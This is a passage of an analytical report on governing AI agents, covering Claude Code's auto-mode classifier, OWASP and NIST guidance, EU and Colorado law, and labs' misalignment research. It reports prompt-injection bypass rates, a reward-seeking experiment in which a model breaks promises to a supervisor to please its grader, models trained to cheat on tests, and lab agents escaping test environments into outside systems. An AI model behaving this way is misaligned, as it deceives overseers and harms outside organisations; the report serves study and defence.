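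The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work would probably refuse more. The fall during a session is stronger evidence of fatigue, since the stakes were low throughout. Ordinary developers would need a very large improvement to match 89%.

The classifier did somewhat worse on actions from real sessions. In March it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to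 live systems themselves.

Two other results are weaker evidence for auto mode than they seem. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The outside test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded is also weak evidence for the classifier. Anthropic reported that only 0.09% of the attacks, on average, succeeded against its latest models in bypass mode without additional safeguards, so the models themselves account for most of the result. In a harder test, artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got past the classifier 12% of the time at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened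 it.

Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. It reported in the same announcement that auto mode users at business customers completed about 25% more code changes.

When auto mode launched in March, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature and said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections much more. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, later accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

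Auto mode is more open than the chatbot's hidden approvals, because users can see that it is on, turn it off, and print its default rules with one command. Willison printed the rules and found that they allowed an agent to install any package already on a project's list, so they would not stop an attacker who had tampered with one of those packages. But a developer can't tell from the rules how the classifier will apply them. For example, the shop's developer can read that the classifier should block uploads of private data, but can't predict whether it will treat a loosely worded request as consent.

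Developers seem to want oversight and control of agents as well as fewer interruptions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what agents had done and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could reach. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were clear limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo. A record of everything the classifier allowed, and why, would meet part of this demand and let a company check Anthropic's figures against its own work.

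## How voluntary guidance becomes a requirement

More than half of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed wanted lasting records of what their agents had done, but few rules yet require companies to keep them. Guidance can become a requirement without a new law, as OWASP's guidance for web applications did when the payment-card standard cited it. A customer can ask about a control before signing a contract, an auditor can check for it, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks it.

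Logging every tool call is a good control to follow through these steps. The online shop would record each time its agent looked up Dana Reyes or sent an email. By December 2026, logging had got this far:

| Step | What it could mean for the shop's logs | Documented case for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping table | Connects agent risks to controls the shop already has | Yes |
| Maturity model | Expects logs from the third of four levels | Yes |
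| Vendor questionnaire | A customer asks whether the shop logs tool calls | None |
| Audit | An auditor inspects the logs | A standard exists, but no published result on this point |
| Insurance | An insurer makes logs a condition of cover | None |
| Government guidance | Officials advise keeping evidence of agents' actions | Yes, voluntary |
| Government purchasing | Agencies buy only agents that keep logs | None |
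| Law | High-risk systems must record events automatically | Passed in the EU, but not yet in force |

Companies usually keep questionnaires and insurance contracts private, so some of the missing cases may exist.

### OWASP's framework crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and the international standards body ISO. It has grown since April, when, according to pkgstats, it covered 41 entries from three lists: ten risks for language-model applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security.

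The crosswalk helps most with getting funding. The shop's security manager may struggle to get money for something called Agent Goal Hijack, but can more easily argue that recording the agent's tool calls is part of a logging control the company's auditors already check every year.

But a match shows only that two documents deal with related subjects. A company could satisfy an older logging control by recording when employees sign in, without recording anything its agent does. Forrester, a research firm that sells its own framework for securing agents, reports that 80% of its 39 controls match at least four other major frameworks. It also warns that controls "use a lot of the same words" in different contexts. The labels also go out of date. The April crosswalk used the 2025 edition of the language-model list, which OWASP has since renumbered.

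### The maturity model

In June 2026 OWASP published a maturity model for judging how well a company's oversight matches the agents it runs. The model is part of *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, OWASP's guide for developers, security professionals and decision-makers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the model's two scales.

The first classifies the agent. AT0 covers AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge or approval. AT1 is an assistant that a vendor fully controls, and AT2 is an AI platform connected to the company's data that can't run arbitrary code. Staff build AT3 agents through configuration, without writing code. AT4 agents write and run code, as the shop's coding agent does, and the company builds AT5 agents itself.

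The second scale grades the company's governance.

| Level | Governance | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No recognition of agents' particular risks | Minimal logs |
| 1 | Pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy | No continuous monitoring |
| 2 | Formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions | Logs established, with periodic monitoring |
| 3 | Policies that software enforces, and kill switches | Live dashboards that track unusual behaviour |

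Each combination of the two is green, yellow or red. A company with an agent in a red cell can buy or build better controls, or it can reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. It is good that the guidance includes the second option, because security vendors sponsor the project and have nothing to sell to a company that chooses it.

The levels describe evidence that a company could show an outsider, such as a written policy, a named owner or a sample of logs. But a company can also grade itself. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, objects that the model leaves out who validated the company's claim. This matters because companies seemed to rate their own DevSecOps practices generously. A company could also reach Level 2 even if its staff click through approvals without reading them.

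Neither the crosswalk nor the maturity model has good adoption data. OWASP reported 10,000 downloads of its 2026 language-model list within 48 hours, but people download many documents they never use. Ariel Fogel, who introduced the maturity model, said most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. That may be true, but Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells AI security, and the magazine reports no figures to support the claim.

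### Questionnaires, audits and insurance

Large customers often send suppliers a security questionnaire or ask for an audit report. The most common report on software suppliers in the United States is SOC 2, and both the crosswalk and Microsoft's toolkit map agent controls to it. A supplier can therefore present its agent logs as part of its SOC 2 evidence, though auditors may not ask for them.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, is closer to a requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes it, also arranges insurance, so auditors and insurers can use the same standard. OWASP compared AIUC-1 with the agentic Top 10 in both directions and identified eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly on agent identity and on containing agents while they run. If the company adopts those suggestions, auditors will check for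 risks that volunteers chose.

An insurer would have reason to require logs, because without them neither it nor the shop could establish whether an attacker, an employee or the agent's own mistake had exposed Dana's address. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) write in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect insurers to adopt published standards when deciding whom to cover, courts to use them when deciding whether a company was negligent, and government buyers to put them in contracts.

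They give no example involving agents. The White House's attestation rule for software suppliers partly supports them, but its withdrawal as a government-wide requirement shows that the process can also be reversed.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, the US standards institute, has little power over private companies, but federal agencies must follow some of its standards and many companies copy them. In January 2026 it published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The request covered threats to agents, ways to secure them and assess their security, and ways to limit and monitor where they act. It named three kinds of danger: attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, backdoors planted in a model, and models that do harm even though nobody has tampered with them. The last kind included models that "pursue misaligned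 objectives", a danger that only one of OWASP's ten agentic entries clearly covers.

The following month NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on a paper about how agents should prove their identity and permissions.

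Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive replies to the January request. Most of those they list came from companies and trade associations, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the main US banking groups. University researchers and the California Privacy Protection Agency also replied. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing documents instead of creating separate rules for agents. They generally considered indirect prompt injection the greatest threat, and several wanted at least one deterministic check outside the model, which a policy engine provides.

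In their responses, Splunk, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the research centre CSET all called logging standards underdeveloped. Splunk sells log-analysis software and would gain from a requirement to keep logs, but the other two have no such product.

One reply, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), tried to measure how well existing guidance covers systems of several agents by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%. That figure seems to be an average score of 1.96 out of 3, not the share of threats covered. If the lowest possible score was 1, as appears likely, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Nguyen et al. also used generative AI to produce the original list of threats, so the percentage is a poor basis for choosing a framework.

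### What NIST has published

NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out in May and reported wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

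The later documents have unfamiliar names because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published the most detailed one, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and collecting and keeping evidence. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), also from October, continued NIST's series of posts on agent identity. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

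None of these requires the shop to log anything. The most likely route to a requirement is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply, which already includes controls on audit records. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. In October, the project's page had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but neither agent version. Once those exist, an agency could require its contractors to log tool calls by citing a control they already know.

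Some practitioner vocabulary has reached official documents. The January request used "indirect prompt injection", which derives from Willison's term, but its footnotes cited only NIST's own work. *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the identity paper also lists the Model Context Protocol among six relevant standards. The October practices recommend much the same limits on access as OWASP, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because both apply the older principle of least privilege. NIST staff also helped review OWASP's agentic list, so ideas may have travelled in either direction.

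Influence is more likely in the definition of an incident. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions don't fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. The October practices then defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits. A footnote excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. The companies' comments may have prompted the definition, but so may the summer's incidents, in which labs' agents broke into other organisations' systems. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also lists updating the institute's general guide to incident response as future work.

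### Two deadlines that moved

When Microsoft released its toolkit in April 2026, it noted that Colorado's AI Act would become enforceable in June and that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply in August. Both dates were law at the time but were later changed.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May, and the original Act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it covers only automated tools used to make "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs or loans. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it drops the general duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires record-keeping and disclosure of AI use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per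 violation.

The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. Duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, Leaseurope reported. The change had been under discussion since autumn 2025, so a company reading Microsoft's post in April could have known that the August date was uncertain.

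Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to let companies have technical standards before the duties apply. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers, so the people who write the standards have a good deal of influence. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and a standard could determine whether that means recording every tool call or only the final decision.

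For now, these laws ask little of the shop's support agent:

- If the agent writes to customers in the EU, its developer must generally make clear that they are dealing with AI. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that this duty kept its date of 2 August 2026.
- The EU's bans also apply. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes new ones from 2 December 2026 on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.
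- Colorado's law imposes nothing until January, and probably won't cover an agent that only answers questions about orders.

By contrast, an agent that sorted job applications for the shop would probably come under both Colorado's law and the EU's later high-risk rules. Older laws matter too. If Dana lives in the EU, sending her address to a stranger is a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation, even if an agent sent it.

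Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies in Colorado will use governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. Because the new law drops the earlier act's duty of care, that evidence may be most useful in other disputes, such as negligence claims.

### Does the EU Act cover labs' tests?

The EU Act also has rules for companies that make general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The first test of this enforcement concerns agents that left their testing environments. During security tests in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case in which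 Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open that month or in January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

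Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that the tests fall under its exemption for research, testing and development on a model before release. A security test in a closed environment seems to fit that description.

Two provisions support the opposite view. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. OpenAI could answer that it never intended such a test, since it had designed its environment to keep the models off the internet. The Act also requires makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale.

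If the labs' reading prevails, the October practices and similar voluntary documents will be the main AI-specific guidance for tests before release. If the Commission's powers do cover these tests, regulators could start using the same practices to judge whether a lab has been careful.

### Who benefits when guidance hardens

A shared requirement lets customers compare suppliers, helps a security manager argue for funding, and establishes who is responsible for failures. But the costs of complying are harder for small companies to bear. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. A three-person company can keep logs, but it may not be able to staff a live monitoring centre.

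Agent identity carries the greatest risk of locking in one design too early. Okta, GoDaddy and others each proposed approaches to NIST that suit their own businesses. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that once NIST chooses one, every other company will have to build to it. They don't think any single company can dominate yet, because the replies to NIST came from sellers of many parts of an agent system. But companies that take part early still have an advantage. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, told financial institutions that by engaging early they may help shape standards before those standards influence purchasing and supervision.

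Logging is a safer subject for an early requirement. A company can meet it with many different products, and as long as the agent can't alter the records, they are useful whether the harm came from an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own aims. The requirement would still need careful wording. A shop that kept Microsoft's default log format could truthfully tell an auditor that it logs every tool call and still be unable to find out who received Dana's address.

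## What the AI labs' research agendas treat as the danger

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) study what a model has learned to aim for, which even a log of every tool call can't show. They study this because they train the models and expect them to become much more capable. Their companies also sell agents, and they mostly warn customers about attackers and mistakes, which are also the main concerns in the practitioner norms.

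### The labs' own documents

In 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), an early attempt at rules for agents. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) in April 2025. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), specifically AI that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* in August 2025.

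Anthropic has since published two successors. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains how the company applies the framework to its products, and its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI's practices fit new EU and Californian rules. OpenAI (2026) still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

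| Document | Assumed source of harm | Remedy | Evidence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unreliable agents, attackers and abusive users | Seven practices for developers, deployers and users | Tests of the whole agent in realistic conditions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Malicious users and misaligned models | Restrict dangerous abilities, train aligned models and limit the harm if training fails | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe |
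| Anthropic, August 2025 | Agents that misread or work against users, prompt injection, privacy leaks | Human control, visible plans and layers of security | Reliable measures of alignment, which Anthropic found hard to build |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Misread intentions and prompt injection | Safeguards in the model, its instructions, its tools and its surroundings | Shared benchmarks |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Systemic risks under EU rules | Risk assessment, mitigation and cybersecurity | A public account of its practices |
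| Anthropic, August 2026 (misalignment section) | Misaligned models, mainly in use inside the lab | Monitoring, sandboxes and code review | Tests of alignment and of covert abilities |

Shavit and colleagues wanted people to agree on basic practices so that, after an accident, everyone could tell who had failed to follow them. In their example, someone outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money.

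OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes seven practices: test whether an agent suits its task, require approval for important actions, set cautious defaults, make the agent's activity visible, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to a responsible person, and keep the ability to turn it off. Most of these reappear in practitioners' later toolkits and guidance, though this doesn't prove that anyone took them from OpenAI. The paper also raised the possibility that approvals would become a "rubber stamp", well before the studies of developers clicking through permission prompts.

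Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that none of the seven covered attackers who hijack an agent, a danger that is now the first entry on both of OWASP's AI lists. They did describe how an agent may get a person to do something the agent isn't allowed to do, a problem that a policy engine can't easily solve. If the online shop stopped its support agent from changing addresses, for example, the agent could email a warehouse worker and ask them to send Dana Reyes's parcel somewhere else, and each email might comply with the written rules.

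They also worried about many agents failing at once because they share a model. A lender whose chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications can keep a few staff to handle those cases. But if a rare fault stops every copy, the same staff can't cope. Managers would also struggle to justify paying for a larger team to prepare for something that had never happened.

### Why labs study misaligned agents

Google DeepMind sorts dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse the user has them, and in misalignment the AI system does, knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include an instinctive bias that the model learned in training. A mistake involves no bad intentions, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations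 or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because they often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily create. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe accidents from human error very rare and should work about as well for AI.

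"Severe" here means significantly harmful to humanity, so hardly anything that could go wrong at the shop would qualify. If the agent confused two customers called Dana Reyes, Google DeepMind would exclude the error both because it is a mistake and because it is far too small. OWASP's incident record suggests that mistakes are common in everyday use, and their exclusion from the agenda is not evidence that they are rare.

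The case for studying misalignment relies on forecasts. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human ability. They find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030 and that AI will then speed up AI research. People would have trouble supervising a system more capable than themselves, and might have little time to correct a problem. They call this an "evidence dilemma", in which developers must prepare for a danger before they have clear evidence of the abilities behind it. A security team can learn from the first few stolen passwords, but waiting to learn from early failures is too dangerous when those failures could be catastrophic. The labs also support research on using models safely when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy.

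Labs are in the best position to do this work. A model would acquire misaligned aims during training, and a lab can save and compare copies from different stages, while its customers see only the finished model.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. Developers hope the model learns to do the task properly, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The scores would be identical as long as the grader rewarded the right behaviour. A user once asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. Stray text in the request suggested a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4.

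*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on how common reward-seeking is. The researchers used checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained each checkpoint further on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that presented its grader's preference as a fact, because a capable model might suspect a test if it were simply told the preference.

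The first tests involved matters of coding style, such as whether to repeat a step with a for-loop or a list comprehension, a more compact form. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions and the user wanted loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the grader wants loops

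The gap would be 100 percentage points if the model always followed the grader and −100 if it always followed the user, because the user always wants the opposite. Using two copies also controls for the simpler explanation that reading about comprehensions makes a model write more of them, since both copies read about both styles.

The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew between the early and late checkpoints. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation in place of the user. When they compared two of these other authorities without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. Training therefore seemed to make the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

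A second set of tests examined honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then discovered that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. A longer paper by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
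|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did whatever it had learned the grader rewarded. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only those runs would have thought the model was very honest.

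The researchers checked their method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. For one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a second model that had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, as expected if the method works.

The experiment doesn't show that the o3 that OpenAI sold behaved this way, because safety training might have changed its behavior. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the tendency, since a model that predicts its grader well will also score well in safety training. They studied only one training run of one model in detail, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Either set of invented documents also made the earlier checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because both sets drew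 attention to honesty.

Still, the result matters to anyone who tests an agent before using it. Suppose the shop ran a trial and its agent correctly reported every failed identity check. If the model had learned to please graders, it might report failures only when the situation looked like a test.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Labs have to decide whether to use their models even when they can't fully trust their tests. Anthropic began publishing its reasoning in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers models up to 15 July, raised the rating from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security staff.

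The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm. It calls severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour in every context, "very unlikely". If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, the report argues, Anthropic's safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

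Anthropic gives four reasons for considering hidden misalignment "very unlikely", but each alone supports only a weaker rating. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained these models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent, but a single flaw could affect several of them. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could mislead both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned everywhere.

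METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

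The distinction matters because good safeguards might also keep a more capable model safe, but limited capability is a reason for confidence only until models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. That threshold concerns a different danger, but the finding is a sign of how fast capabilities are changing.

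METR called its October review relatively lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't check the evidence behind every statement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data.

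Anthropic and METR have concentrated on agents that labs use themselves. Anthropic argues that its customers' use of a model is less likely to lead to catastrophe than its own use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The shop would therefore learn little about whether its own agent might leak an address, even from a well-supported rating of "low".

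### What labs ask of their customers

Anthropic stresses other dangers when it writes for the companies that use its agents. *Trustworthy agents in practice* names two main risks, that agents will misread what users want and that attackers will use prompt injection. It divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. Anthropic encourages customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and where they let it operate.

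Willison or OWASP could have given the same advice. Neither of the two risks involves a misaligned agent, although eight months earlier Anthropic had called agents that actively work against their users' interests the more worrying case. It had also admitted that alignment was hard to measure, and said human control and transparency would be particularly important until it had better measures.

The change of emphasis makes practical sense because customers can't retrain the model. Backslash Security, a security vendor, presents the four layers as a division of responsibility, like the one between a cloud company and its customers. It assigns the model to the provider and tells readers, "You don't control this layer." The shop can immediately take away its agent's access to old orders, but it has to take the provider's word about what the model learned in training. METR's review suggests that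 the provider doesn't have strong evidence about this either.

Some of the labs' alignment work does reach customers through the product. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing to ask instead of making assumptions. According to Anthropic, on complex tasks Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. An agent with this habit might ask the shop's worker which Dana Reyes they meant. But the figures don't show whether Claude pauses at the right moments. A model could also learn to pause only where a grader is likely to reward it.

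Customers can't easily compare one lab's agents with another's, even on the ordinary risks. Anthropic acknowledges that no rigorous standard test exists for how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they admit uncertainty. Each company uses its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Anthropic would like NIST and industry groups to maintain shared tests.

### Researchers who are also vendors

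The labs probably influence everyday practice more through their products than through their safety papers. They created formats such as the Model Context Protocol and AGENTS.md, and set defaults such as auto mode. The labs also work on the practitioners' main problem, prompt injection. Anthropic helps test published defences, monitors its traffic for such attacks, and hires outsiders to attempt them. A lab that finds a weakness can change the model or the default settings for every customer, which a volunteer at OWASP can't do.

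Anthropic also decides how seriously to take its own warnings. In an information sheet for business customers, it warns that advanced AI systems might hide their true capabilities or intentions, posing significant risks "in enterprise settings". It then cites research suggesting that Claude is more trustworthy than other leading models. Both statements may be true, but together they turn a research concern into a reason to buy from Anthropic. Security vendors use the OWASP lists in much the same way.

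A lab that sells agents also faces pressure on its safety work. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Shavit and colleagues anticipated a smaller version of this problem in 2023. If a second copy of the model reads everything an agent writes, the cost of running the agent may double, so companies that compete on price have a reason to monitor less.

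Benton was leaving to join METR. Through such moves, METR gains people who know how labs work, but a lab's reviewers may then be its former employees. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI have a similar overlap.

### The practitioners' objection and the labs' reply

A security manager could fairly object that misalignment is hard to observe and that advice about it is hard to apply. RK's argument that the workflow, not the model, is usually the weak point is one version of this objection. The shop's manager can count misdirected emails, but a model that behaves well to please a grader would leave the same logs as one that behaves well for the right reasons, at least while it expected someone to check. The manager also couldn't repeat the grader experiment, which requires further training of two copies of the model. The difficulty of observing misalignment probably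 makes it harder for a norm to form, because colleagues can't object to a breach they can't see.

The labs' answer begins with the evidence dilemma, since the danger may be hardest to see in the systems where it matters most. Højmark and colleagues add that a model trying to please its grader would also produce good test scores, so developers should look for the problem during training and not only after release. The labs can also cite behaviour outside their own experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and other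 incidents that summer to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

This is a good argument for labs to do the research, but the shop can do less with it. Narrow permissions would still be the shop's best protection, as they are against attackers and mistakes. The research also gives the shop reason to ask, when choosing a provider, whether outsiders have reviewed the provider's evidence about alignment and how much of it they saw.

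The shop also shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning, and that even the reasoning a model writes while it works may not be what determined its answer. As a similar precaution, Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. If the agent reports that Dana Reyes passed an identity check, the worker should check the database's own log for the result.

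## Whose threat models are encoded and what they miss

Practitioners have mostly written rules against attackers, while the labs' safety research mostly concerns misaligned models. The table compares the main norms and research agendas on the five sources of harm. "Control" means software outside the agent's model can enforce a check against that source. "Advice" means protection depends on a person, a company or the agent following a recommendation.

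| | Attacker | User | Mistaken agent | Misaligned agent | Operator or provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta and Rule of Two | Control | No | No | No | No |
| *12 Factor Agents* | No | No | Control | No | No |
| OWASP's agentic list | Control | Advice | Control | Control | No |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Control | Control | Control | Control | No |
| Instruction files and skills | Advice | No | Advice | No | No |
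| Permission prompts | Advice | No | Advice | Advice | No |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Control | No | Control | Control | No |
| OpenAI's seven practices | No | Advice | Advice | No | Advice |
| Google DeepMind's agenda | No | Control | No | Control | No |
| Anthropic's risk report (misalignment section) | No | No | No | Control | No |

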